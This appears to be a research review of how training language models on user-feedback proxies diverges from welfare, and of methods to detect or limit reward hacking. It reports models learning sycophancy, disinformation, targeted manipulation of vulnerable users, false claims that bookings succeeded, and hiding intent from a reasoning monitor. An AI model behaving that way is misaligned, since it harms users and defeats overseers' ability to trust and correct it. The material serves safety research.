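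Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline tests, including tests of behaviour, and the results generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which none of the tests required for release measured. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

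By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that the model was misbehaving. That night they changed its standing instructions to limit the harm, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was a weak check because OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and training had just pushed the model towards replies that earn a thumbs up. A model that had learned to please people at the expense of their interests would therefore probably do well. The testers, who had no such score, came closest to noticing the problem.

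The episode is less useful as evidence about the thumbs-up signal itself, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish figures for how much sycophancy rose or how much each change contributed. It added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a launch over qualitative concerns even when A/B results look good.

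### Engagement and what users say they want

Neither company's published results include what users would have chosen on reflection. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked 806 users of Twitter (now X) a version of that question. Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet for two minutes, and used the predictions to decide what to show. This is close to best-of-N selection with a learned reward, except that people rather than a language model wrote the candidates.

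For each participant, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all of them in random order. The table gives the difference between the algorithm's tweets and the recent ones, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |
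| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility to the other political side | | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | | −0.17 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. By users' own account, it served them very slightly better overall than a plain list of recent tweets, but worse on politics. A company that looked only at the overall figure would have missed that the learned metric and users' stated preferences diverged on political tweets.

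Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the same tweets by what each person said they wanted. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. Stated preference is therefore also a flawed proxy, and someone who values exposure to opposing views might rate the re-ranked feed lower.

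The audit covers a single point in time, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The effects on attitudes may not last. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment by Guess and co-authors, who changed the ranking on Facebook and Instagram and found no significant effect on hostility between political camps, measured between two weeks and three months later.

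### Competing for simulated customers and voters

Researchers who want to optimize a metric more strongly often use simulated people, which is cheaper and can't hurt anyone. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated customers, voters and readers. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news articles. Each task had 1,024 training items and 1,024 test items.

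A model wrote two versions of every item. An audience of 20 personas, simulated by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the version most of the audience preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the reasons the audience gave for its choices. Neither method trains a separate reward model, so both optimise the metric directly.

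The trained models then competed with the originals for the same kind of audience. The biggest improvement was Qwen's on social media, where it won 57.5% of contests after training with text feedback, compared with the 50% expected from evenly matched models. GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful content, and human evaluators checked GPT-4o's accuracy. The paper's most striking figure is a 188.6% increase in disinformation. The table gives the share of messages flagged before and after training with text feedback.

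| Behaviour | Qwen | Relative change | Llama | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% → 1.27% | +39.6% | 2.28% → 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Populism in campaign statements | 26.69% → 29.87% | +11.9% | 23.02% → 24.97% | +8.5% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70% → 7.23% | +26.8% | 5.08% → 6.41% | +26.2% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.60% → 1.86% | +16.3% | 0.98% → 1.37% | +39.8% |
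| Disinformation in posts | 1.66% → 4.79% | +188.6% | 7.78% → 5.53% | −28.9% |

Qwen's disinformation nearly tripled but started so low that it was still below Llama's. Llama's fell from 7.78% to 5.53% with text feedback and to 6.64% with plain fine-tuning, although Llama also became more popular with the audience. A model can therefore become more popular without producing more disinformation. Llama began with far more fabricated details than Qwen, so perhaps it had more to gain by dropping them.

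Some of the increases are also small in absolute terms. If each test product had one pitch, Qwen's misrepresentations rose from about 9 to 13 in 1,024, which could easily be chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the rise in its social media disinformation from about 17 posts to 49. The overall pattern is more convincing because harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and behaviour, even though the models were instructed to be truthful.

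The abstract pairs figures from different runs, which makes the trade-off look neater than it was. It reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside 14.0% more deceptive marketing. The sales gain comes from plain fine-tuning of Llama, which raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%, while the 14.0% comes from text feedback. For elections, the gain in votes comes from Llama, but the increases in disinformation and populism come from Qwen, whose gain in votes was about half as large.

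El and Zou later showed 925 pairs of product descriptions to people, who preferred the trained Llama's version 56.2% of the time. So the gain in appeal carried over from simulated customers to real ones. The test doesn't show whether the descriptions misled anyone. One text in the study called a watch case "silicone" when its listing didn't mention silicone, and another changed a death toll from at least 78 to 80. These errors might affect a reader's welfare very little.

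### Harm aimed at a few users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) report greater harm in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained the chatbot Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, on thumbs up or down from simulated users, then repeated the process on its new replies. They used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which makes replies with a thumbs up more likely and replies with a thumbs down less likely, without a separate reward model.

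"On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback" describes four situations in which a user might reward a chatbot for bad behaviour. Some users wanted approval for taking drugs or stealing, and others for extreme political views. Some were unsure about doing something risky and rated the chatbot well if they did it and enjoyed it. The rest wanted to book a trip, didn't know that the booking tool had failed, and disliked hearing about errors.

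Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging drug use and theft, agreeing with extreme views, leaving out the dangers of risky choices, and claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful. The researchers had built simulated users who reward harm, so the result mostly confirms that further training can overcome a model's earlier safety training.

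In their more important experiment, only some of the therapy users were exploitable. A short description of each user portrayed the exploitable ones as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when just 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to give everyone else sensible advice. The researchers found that the exact wording of the descriptions didn't matter.

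This would have little effect on an average. If the chat company had such an assistant, and the 2% of users who were exploitable each scored three points lower on its ten-point survey, the mean would fall by 0.06. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect the problem either. Scores on those tests often barely changed when every user was exploitable, and the differences vanished when 2% were.

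Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, which did little to stop the harm but improved scores on standard tests. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the data, which often helped. But in the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking people out of travelling instead.

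Real people would not reward harm as reliably as these simulated users did, but the result only requires that a few people in a large population sometimes do. Williams and colleagues didn't test this on real users, because repeatedly deploying such a chatbot would be costly and possibly unethical.

### Following people for weeks

A safer way to study real users is to instruct an assistant how to behave and see how people fare. For *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,400 Americans and randomly assigned them to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none. Over three weeks, those with an assistant had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. All the assistants ran on the same version of GPT-4o.

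People who used the sycophantic assistant found the conversations more helpful, felt better after them and felt more understood than people who used the neutral one. The sycophantic assistant would probably have received more hearts. In a separate study, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic assistant. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

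After three weeks, however, the sycophantic group was less satisfied with its real-world social interactions than the neutral group, rating them 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The time its members spent with other people had not changed relative to the neutral group, but they now felt almost as well understood by the assistant as by the people in their lives. They were also closer to being as willing to seek advice from the assistant as from friends and family.

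This result is the closest to the chat company's invented trial, because the assistant users liked most did slightly worse on something that matters to their lives. But the evidence for the loss is modest. The difference is 0.19 points, and social satisfaction was an exploratory outcome, though preregistered. The study found no significant difference in how well participants felt understood by other people, in their intellectual humility or in their emotional well-being. The researchers also chose topics on which uncritical agreement could be costly, so the effect may be smaller in everyday use. They created the sycophancy with a prompt, so the study shows how a sycophantic assistant affects people, but not that training on hearts would produce one.

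Ibrahim and colleagues report that other studies of similar length reached the same conclusion about emotional well-being. One of them, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), varied how strongly an assistant sought a relationship with its users and followed them through 20 daily sessions. In another, by Luettgau and co-authors, people readily took an AI's personal advice but were no better off for it. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues cite that result in *Position* (2026) to argue that developers should offer an optional mode trained for long-term well-being. They suggest asking willing users to complete established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, days or weeks after a conversation.

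### No study measured a composite index

None of these studies measured a composite welfare index, and none trained an assistant on a learned reward and then tracked its users' well-being. Ibrahim and colleagues came closest to having the components of such an index, but they analysed each outcome separately. Participants in the sycophantic condition felt better after conversations but worse about their social lives, so an index combining the two could have risen or fallen depending on the weights.

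In *Optimising for Flourishing*, Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) found much theory about how AI might affect human flourishing but relatively little empirical research estimating the causal effect of using chatbots. They propose an index covering physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. They haven't yet set its weights from data or tested it in a trial, and they warn against treating it as a ready-made reward.

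| Study | Metric | Separate reward model? | What else was measured | Did it get worse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Hearts from real users | Yes | Learned helpfulness and safety scores | Yes, both |
| OpenAI | Thumbs up and down from real users | Not stated | Offline tests; testers' impressions | Tests looked good; some testers had doubts |
| Milli and colleagues | Engagement by real users | Yes, predictors of engagement | Whether users wanted such tweets | Slightly better overall; worse for political tweets |
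| El and Zou | Choices by simulated audiences | No | Deception, disinformation, populism, unsafe encouragement | Yes in nine of ten cases; disinformation in Llama's posts fell |
| Williams and colleagues | Thumbs up and down from simulated users | No | Harmful behaviour; standard safety tests | Behaviour did; test scores often barely changed |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | None; prompts set the behaviour | No | Social satisfaction; emotional well-being | Social satisfaction, slightly; no difference in emotional well-being |

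## Whether the divergence can be detected during training

Ibrahim and colleagues needed 1,400 participants and three weeks to find a small drop in people's satisfaction with their social lives. Engineers at a company that trains on hearts can check the heart count, the reward model's scores and the policy's KL divergence every day. They would like to use one of these to detect when further training starts to lower the index.

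### What a record of the metric can't show

In the fixed-budget example, each country in the records divided its budget equally, so its scores for income, health and education were identical. The arithmetic and geometric means of identical numbers are equal, so the two indices give every country the same score, and both correlate perfectly with income.

Suppose a country has a total of 1.5 points across income, health and education, and officials raise income from 0.5 to 0.7 and then to 1.0 by cutting the other two equally. If the arithmetic mean is the right index, the country stays at 0.5. If the geometric mean is right, it falls to 0.397. The income metric is 0.5, 0.7 and then 1.0 in both cases, so every average, trend or correlation that an analyst computes from it is also the same.

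An alarm is a rule that turns the record into a decision to stop or carry on. Because the record is equally likely under both indices,

P(alarm | index falling) = P(alarm | index steady)

If the officials accept false alarms in 5% of runs, they will catch 5% of the real falls, the same share they would catch by stopping 5% of runs at random.

The same problem would arise even if everyone agreed on the geometric mean. A country with a growing budget could also record incomes of 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0 while its health and education kept pace. Measuring health and education would distinguish it from the country with the fixed budget. The choice of mean would still be a value judgement that someone has to make before looking at the results.

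Predicted hearts don't help detect the divergence, because the reward model learned its scores from hearts. Transcripts contain information that the metric leaves out, but using them as evidence requires an assumption about which replies are good for people. Detecting the divergence therefore requires either measuring what the metric omits or making an assumption about it.

### Auditing the index

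Engineers can check for the divergence directly by auditing the policy during training. At regular intervals, they save a copy of the policy, called a checkpoint, and assign it to a random sample of users. They measure every component of the index and combine the components with weights fixed in advance. They then plot the average index and the average metric over training and look for a stretch where the metric rises while the index falls.

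The samples have to be large enough to distinguish a fall from chance. To compare two checkpoints, the number of cases needed at each is

n = 2 · (z_α + z_β)² / δ²

where δ is the fall in standard deviations, z_α is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and z_β is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. For a fall of 0.1 standard deviations, n is 2 × 7.85 / 0.01, or about 1,570. If the company's survey scores have a standard deviation of 2 points on a ten-point scale, that is a fall of 0.2 points. If only one user in five answers the survey, the company has to invite about 7,850 people per checkpoint, and those who answer may differ from those who don't.

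Detecting a fall half as large takes four times as many cases. An assistant that lowered the scores of 2% of users by three points each would lower the average by 0.06 points, or 0.03 standard deviations, and the company would need to survey about 17,400 users per checkpoint to detect this. If the company could identify the exploitable users and survey only them, fewer than ten per checkpoint would be enough.

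The turning point is hard to find for the same reason. In the fixed-budget example, the index falls more than seven times as far over the last 0.1 of income as over the first 0.1 past the peak, so detecting the early drop would take more than 50 times as many cases as detecting the later one.

If the company surveyed the same users before the test, and their earlier scores correlate at 0.7 with their later ones, adjusting for the earlier scores cuts the requirement from 1,570 to about 800. But with ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. Lowering the level to 0.5% to correct for this raises the requirement from 1,570 to about 2,660.

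The index may rise before it falls, so a late checkpoint can match the starting point and still be worse than one in the middle. The company could instead compare each checkpoint with the one that has the best audit result so far, but that result is probably partly luck, so later checkpoints will tend to look worse even if nothing has changed. Measuring the apparent best checkpoint again with new users removes this bias.

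Because surveys are expensive, developers often ask another language model to judge the replies, which brings that model's errors into the audit. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) compared two models from different families that could serve as the standard of quality. The two models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Chat assistants get mostly open-ended prompts, so an auditor could reach opposite conclusions about one depending on which model judged its replies.

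### When the index arrives late

If a round of training takes two days and the survey takes 90, the company completes 45 more rounds before it learns how a checkpoint's users fared.

If the officials in the fixed-budget example start at an income of 0.3 and add 0.01 each round, the index starts at 0.476 and peaks at 0.500 in round 20. The audit of the starting point arrives in round 45, when the index has fallen to 0.472. The audit of the peak arrives in round 65, when the index is 0.416. Even then, the officials won't know it was the peak until a lower result comes in.

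A slow survey also has to measure the effects of a single policy. If every user gets each new version of the assistant, a 90-day survey mixes the effects of 45 versions. The company can avoid this by keeping each audit group on its own checkpoint for the full 90 days.

Some components can be measured sooner than others, so the company could ask about sleep after a week and use a surrogate index to forecast the rest, as Athey and colleagues did with early employment records. But as training changes the policy, early outcomes may no longer predict later ones, and each full survey can check the forecast only for the policy as it was 45 rounds earlier. With national statistics, the delay can be years.

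### Runs that recorded both scores

In some tasks, researchers can measure the true score immediately. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward depended on how many citations, legal jargon terms and words a reply contained, and not on whether the answer was right. They used GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimisation), which samples several replies to the same prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. They logged correctness throughout training but didn't use it in the reward.

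They tested three early checkpoints on 84 questions that they had kept out of training:

| Training step | Logged KL | Proxy reward | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.00093 | −0.350 | 42 of 84 (50%) |
| 30 | 0.00198 | −0.342 | 37 of 84 (44%) |
| 45 | 0.00725 | −0.088 | 28 of 84 (33%) |

The 17-point fall is uncertain because there were so few questions. Treating the two sets of answers as independent gives a 95% interval of about 2 to 31 points. The fall was much clearer after all 476 steps, when accuracy on a separate set of 320 questions dropped from 50.0% to 7.2%.

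Most of that fall came from missing answers. The prompt asked for the answer on the last line, but the reward kept rising with extra words past the 256-token limit on replies, so long replies were cut off before reaching it. The share of replies with a properly formatted answer dropped from 90% to 11%. Sahoo and Shenk can't tell how much of this was due to the cut-off and how much to a learned habit of not answering. They also ran the experiment only once.

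The rolling correlation between the proxy and the true score was a poor indicator of divergence. Over windows of 128 replies, it stayed near zero and ended at −0.020, well within one standard error (about 0.09) of zero. The model began at chance on these questions, so there was little correlation for training to weaken. Correlation within each window also misses changes between windows, such as a steady rise in the average proxy score while accuracy falls.

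Detection also depended on the choice of true score. Sahoo and Shenk logged +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. On the 320 questions, that score averaged 0.10 before training and about 0.03 after it, because the answers lost after training included nearly as many wrong ones as right ones. The score therefore showed almost no change while the share of correct answers fell by 43 points. A lawyer and a student might give different weights to a wrong answer and no answer.

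Another of their measures, the Regret Gap, tracks how far the proxy has pulled ahead of the true score. It is based on the assumption that the two move together during the first tenth of training. But the fall from 50% to 33% in the table happened within that period, so the measure may have counted early damage as normal.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a similar split in a model trained to answer questions by searching for evidence. The reward was the sum of points for correctness and points for behaviour such as citing evidence and searching efficiently. Exact match is the share of answers identical to the expected one.

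| Step | Training score | Exact match on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | Rising | About 26.8% |
| 1,000 | About 0.50 | About 19.9% |
| 1,302 | Collapse | Bad |
| 1,416 | Collapse again, after doubling the length limit | Bad |

Verma dates the divergence to step 1,302, but exact match had already fallen by step 1,000. The table has no reading between steps 500 and 1,000, so it can't show when the fall began. Detecting a fall of this size with 80% power takes about 590 questions per checkpoint. Verma also describes a 36-question evaluation whose ranking changed when the number of questions rose to 500.

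The search agent's reward included correctness, but the total didn't show that correctness was declining. Plotting each component separately is an easy check when a reward has several. It doesn't help the chat company, whose reward consists only of hearts.

In other runs, test accuracy stalls rather than falls. On two reasoning tasks in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026), accuracy rose steeply on the training questions but stagnated or fluctuated on test questions. The paper proposes a detector based on gradients, the adjustments that training makes to a model, for developers who have no test accuracy to check during training.

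### An alarm that reads the replies

Transcripts can also show signs of divergence. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes CHERRL, a training environment with a known flaw in its reward. A language model scores each reply against written criteria, and the proxy adds a bonus of 0.5 if the reply has a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The researchers record the score with and without the bonus.

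Researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on eight combinations of task and feature, using a proxy score that included a bonus for the feature. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight. The researchers dated the onset to the point where the proxy score had clearly separated from the score without the bonus and the feature was common among high-scoring replies. They then gave the training records to a detector, an AI agent that could read the prompts, criteria, replies and proxy scores but not the scores without the bonus.

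| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Detector's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 | 75 |
| Health questions | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 86 |
| Following instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 132 |
| Following instructions | A fixed format | 0.86 | 301 | 383 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 454 |
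| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 482 |

The odds ratio measures how strongly the feature was associated with good replies in the first 60 steps, and a value above 1 means that they tended to occur together. The model generally exploited features with higher ratios sooner, perhaps because training reinforced these features along with good replies. A feature that looks harmless in early data may therefore be the first one the model exploits, although six runs are weak evidence for a general rule.

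The detector came within 16 steps of the onset in five runs and was 82 steps late in the other. This doesn't contradict the impossibility argument, because the detector had access to the replies as well as the metric, and its underlying language model could judge quality independently of the metric. For example, it could treat self-praise as irrelevant to the quality of an answer about health. The planted features were also simple, and all six runs contained hacking, so they don't measure how often the detector would raise a false alarm in runs without it.

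A chat company could use such an agent to notice that its assistant had started saying goodbye more often. The company would still need the survey or someone's judgement to decide whether the goodbyes were bad for people.

### KL divergence

Two replies from earlier examples can test the more indirect signals. The reward model wrongly predicts that the page of emojis will earn hearts, which is purely an estimation error. The warm goodnight does earn hearts but doesn't help the user, so it mostly illustrates the gap between the metric and the index.

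KL divergence from the old assistant rises sharply when the policy starts writing emojis. The old assistant almost never wrote them, so a policy that writes only emojis has a KL divergence of 9.2 nats. A policy that says a warm goodbye in half of its conversations, up from one in ten, has a divergence of only 0.51 nats.

Small but important changes in behaviour barely raise the KL divergence. Meta's aggressive assistant said "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.72%. If nothing else had changed, this would have added about 0.017 nats. A helpful change of the same size would add the same amount. Wang and colleagues make this objection to KL tracking in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, and note that overoptimisation routinely occurs even under strict KL limits.

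Accuracy in the legal run fell at a KL of 0.00725, which seems extremely low but may be a per-token average, since GRPO software usually logs KL that way. If so, the total for a reply of 136 tokens, the average length early in training, would be about 1 nat. Comparing KL readings from different sources requires knowing whether each is a per-token average or a total.

A large KL divergence can also accompany an improvement, so a fixed KL threshold could stop a run that is going well. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared standard reinforcement learning with R2M, which keeps updating the reward model during training. The R2M policies moved further from the reference policy and did better on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges the replies. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the length-adjusted win rate was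 34.5% with R2M, compared with 28.4% under the standard method.

KL divergence in effect measures how far the policy has moved from the replies that the reward model learned from. Estimation error tends to grow with that distance. But the gap between the metric and the index exists even at a KL of zero, because the old assistant's goodnight messages also received hearts they didn't deserve.

### Disagreement between reward models

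Developers can train several reward models on the same data from different random starting points and measure how much their scores differ. The scores have to be roughly similar where there are plenty of labels, but the models can extrapolate differently elsewhere. For the page of emojis, one model might predict a heart with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, which would warn developers that the scores may be unreliable there.

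Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that a policy optimised against one reward model didn't necessarily score better under another trained on the same data. Averaging several reward models reduced overoptimisation, especially if they came from separate pretraining runs. Some forms of reward hacking remained because all the models made similar errors.

Afrin and Shihab explain why disagreement can't reveal such mistakes. In a simple version of their model, reward model j gives a reply the score

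r_j = q + c + u_j

where q is the reply's true quality, c is an error that all the models share, and u_j is an error of its own. With J models and independent errors, the variance of the error in their average score is

Var(c) + Var(u)/J

while the expected disagreement is

Var(u) · (J − 1)/J

Disagreement among the models does not include their shared error c. If five models have a shared error with a variance of 1 and individual errors with a variance of 0.25, their disagreement is 0.2 and the variance of their average's error is 1.05. If five models have no shared error and individual errors with a variance of 4, their disagreement is 3.2 but the variance of their average's error is 0.8. An alarm based on disagreement would flag the second group, even though its average is more accurate.

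No method that uses only the scores can detect an error that all the models share. Adding any amount to a reply's quality and subtracting it from the shared error leaves every score unchanged. Suppose five heart models score the warm goodnight at 1.4, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.6. Those scores are equally consistent with a reply worth 1.5 and no shared error, or a reply worth −0.2 and a shared error of 1.7. Afrin and Shihab conclude that finding the shared error requires an outside measure of quality or further assumptions.

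The outside measure must have little random noise, because noise in it looks exactly like an error shared by all the models. Using two outside measures with independent errors can remove this effect. Detection also requires many cases. When Afrin and Shihab tried to certify a limit on the error from 80 pairs of answers to mathematics problems, the limit was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs.

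Their other tests with real models suggest that judges share a substantial part of their error. In one, four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. In another, a small model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems. Choosing answers by the average score of five judges instead of the score of one raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The small model solved only 3% of problems, so these results may not apply to stronger models.

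The reward from an ensemble of evaluators can also keep rising after quality starts to fall. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on such a reward first got better at GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With longer training, its accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, much as happened with a single evaluator. The ensemble's curve was smoother, which might have made the run look healthier.

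### Outliers inside a reward model

A reward model turns each reply into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, before producing a score. *InfoRM* (2024) describes a reward model that compresses this list, keeping only the information that predicts people's preferences. Engineers can then check whether the trained policy's replies lie far from the cluster of the old policy's replies.

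A later paper, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), measures this with the Mahalanobis distance:

d(z) = √[ (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) ]

Here z is the list of numbers that represents a reply, μ is the average of z for the old policy, and Σ describes how those numbers vary together. Suppose two of the numbers measure warmth and length, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the old policy's warm replies tend to be long, with a correlation of 0.9. A reply 2 above average on both has a distance of about 2.1. A reply 2 above average in warmth and 2 below in length has a distance of about 8.9, although neither number is unusual by itself.

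*InfoRM* found that outliers in its reward model's compressed representation consistently matched overoptimised replies. Outliers in an ordinary reward model didn't, so according to the paper, using them to detect overoptimisation may not work there. A company that wants to use this method may therefore have to train its reward model with a compressed representation from the start.

The page of emojis would probably be an outlier, but a warm goodnight wouldn't be, because the old assistant wrote many of them. The compression could even make the gap between the metric and the index harder to find, because a reward model trained on hearts can discard information about features of a reply that affect someone's sleep but not their use of the heart button.

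### The policy's hidden states

Huang and colleagues found that a policy's hidden states, its internal representation, were more similar for replies with the same human preference label than for replies with different labels, particularly in the later layers. R2M uses this by feeding the last-layer hidden states into the reward model, which can then adjust as the policy changes.

After training, the R2M reward models chose the preferred reply in 77.4% and 78.6% of test pairs for two different policies, compared with 72.3% for the original reward model. The benefit disappeared when the researchers replaced the hidden states with random noise, so the states carried useful information. This is evidence that hidden states can reduce estimation error, but R2M corrects the reward and doesn't include a warning for when it diverges from the intended goal.

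R2M also collects no new labels. At each step, it takes the replies that its own reward model scored highest and lowest, and trains that model to prefer the highest. If the chat company used R2M and the warm goodnight scored highest, the next update would treat it as the better reply, so the original hearts would still determine what counts as good.

Wang and colleagues' survey describes a signal that does warn of reward hacking. Miao and co-authors found that the total size of the activations in the policy's final layer dropped sharply as reward hacking set in. They call this drop energy loss and interpret it as a sign that the policy has started to ignore the user's message and rely on a template. Tracking energy loss might have caught Meta's assistant saying goodbye to a user who had typed gibberish. There is less reason to expect it to reveal flattery tailored to a particular user, because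 such flattery depends closely on what the user wrote.

Another approach is to look for knowledge that the policy acquires before it misbehaves. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, report that models learn to judge whether an answer is correct, to predict whether the proxy will accept it, and to reason about differences between the two judgments. A score based on probes of these abilities predicted when hacking would begin and how severe it would be, even while visible hacking was still rare. Suppressing the corresponding activations reduced hacking, which suggests that they help cause it.

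In those experiments, a true reward defined the correct answer. To build a similar probe, the chat company would need examples of replies that earn hearts but leave people worse off, and it would have to measure the index to find them.

### Which errors the indirect signals miss

These results mostly support the view that indirect signals detect estimation error but miss the gap between the metric and the index. However, ensembles can miss estimation error when reward models built from similar language models extrapolate in the same wrong way. KL divergence and outlier measures may react to the gap if a policy exploits it hard enough to change its replies drastically, but they would react to an equally drastic improvement too, as would the anomaly detectors of Pan and co-authors.

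A signal can reveal part of the gap if it draws on knowledge from outside the metric. Wang and colleagues' survey describes evaluator stress tests, which change either the formatting or the content of a reply and compare the effects on its score. The chat company could delete the kind wishes from a reply, then restore them and delete the advice. If removing the wishes lowered the score more, the engineers would know that the reward model gave more weight to warmth than to advice. They could call this a fault only because they already believed that advice matters more.

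Any detector also becomes less reliable once training optimises against it. The survey cites work by Baker et al. in which a monitor caught reward hacking by reading a model's written reasoning. When the researchers included the monitor in training, models learned to hide their intention while continuing to hack. A company that repeatedly picks the checkpoint with the lowest disagreement or the fewest outliers is also optimising against its detector, though less strongly.

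More heart labels would improve the reward models but make disagreement between them less useful as a warning. With unlimited labels, five models trained on hearts would all give the warm goodnight the same inflated score.

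## Limiting the damage when a proxy must be used

A company that can't tell whether training has begun to lower the index can still limit how far the index could fall. Each method requires knowing something in advance, such as how closely hearts track the index or how easily the assistant can earn hearts without helping anyone.

### Stopping early

The simplest precaution is to stop training before the index starts to fall. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) use geometry to work out when to stop. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, a list of how often it takes each action in each situation. A policy's average reward is the sum of each action's reward times its frequency, so a reward function amounts to a fixed direction in the space of frequencies. The possible policies fill a region with flat sides, because no frequency can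 fall below zero.

Suppose an assistant can answer a message in three ways. On an invented common scale, a warm goodnight scores 1.0 for hearts and 0.4 on the index, a useful question scores 0.8 and 1.0, and a refusal scores 0 on both. The assistant starts by using all three equally often, and training shifts that mix in the direction that increases hearts fastest.

| Stage | Goodnights | Questions | Refusals | Average metric | Average index |
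|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| No refusals left | 56% | 44% | 0% | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| End | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.40 |

At first, training replaces refusals with both questions and goodnights, which raises the index. Once no refusals are left, the policy is at a boundary of the region and has to change direction, even though the reward's direction stays the same. It can then earn more hearts only by replacing questions with goodnights, which lowers the index.

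How likely this is depends on the angle θ between the metric and the index, measured after removing any part of each that no change of policy can affect. At 0° they rank all policies the same way. In the example θ is about 47°. If a step makes an angle φ with the metric's direction, the metric rises in proportion to cos φ. The index could be up to θ further away, so it might fall once φ + θ exceeds 90°, which happens when cos φ < sin θ. The rule is therefore to stop as soon as

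gain in the metric per unit of distance < sin θ × the steepest possible gain

In the example, the steepest gain is 0.75 per unit of distance, so the threshold is about 0.55. The first stretch gains 0.75 and the second only 0.14, so the company stops at the corner, where the index peaks. If it had wrongly believed that θ was at most 10°, the threshold would have been 0.13, and the company would have continued to the end and finished with a lower index than it started with.

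Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds, including grids, cliffs and random networks of up to 512 states. Each proxy was a blend of the true reward and a random one. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure depends on how they generated the rewards, so it is weak evidence of how often training on hearts would go wrong.

The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It has to stop when any index within the angle θ might fall, even if the real index would have kept rising. The loss was smaller when θ was small.

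The company would still have to find the angle θ. The researchers suggest estimating it from the learning method and the amount of data, or from an expensive measurement of the true reward. For a reward model trained on hearts, the first approach doesn't account for the gap between hearts and the welfare index, which also contributes to θ.

### Staying near the old policy

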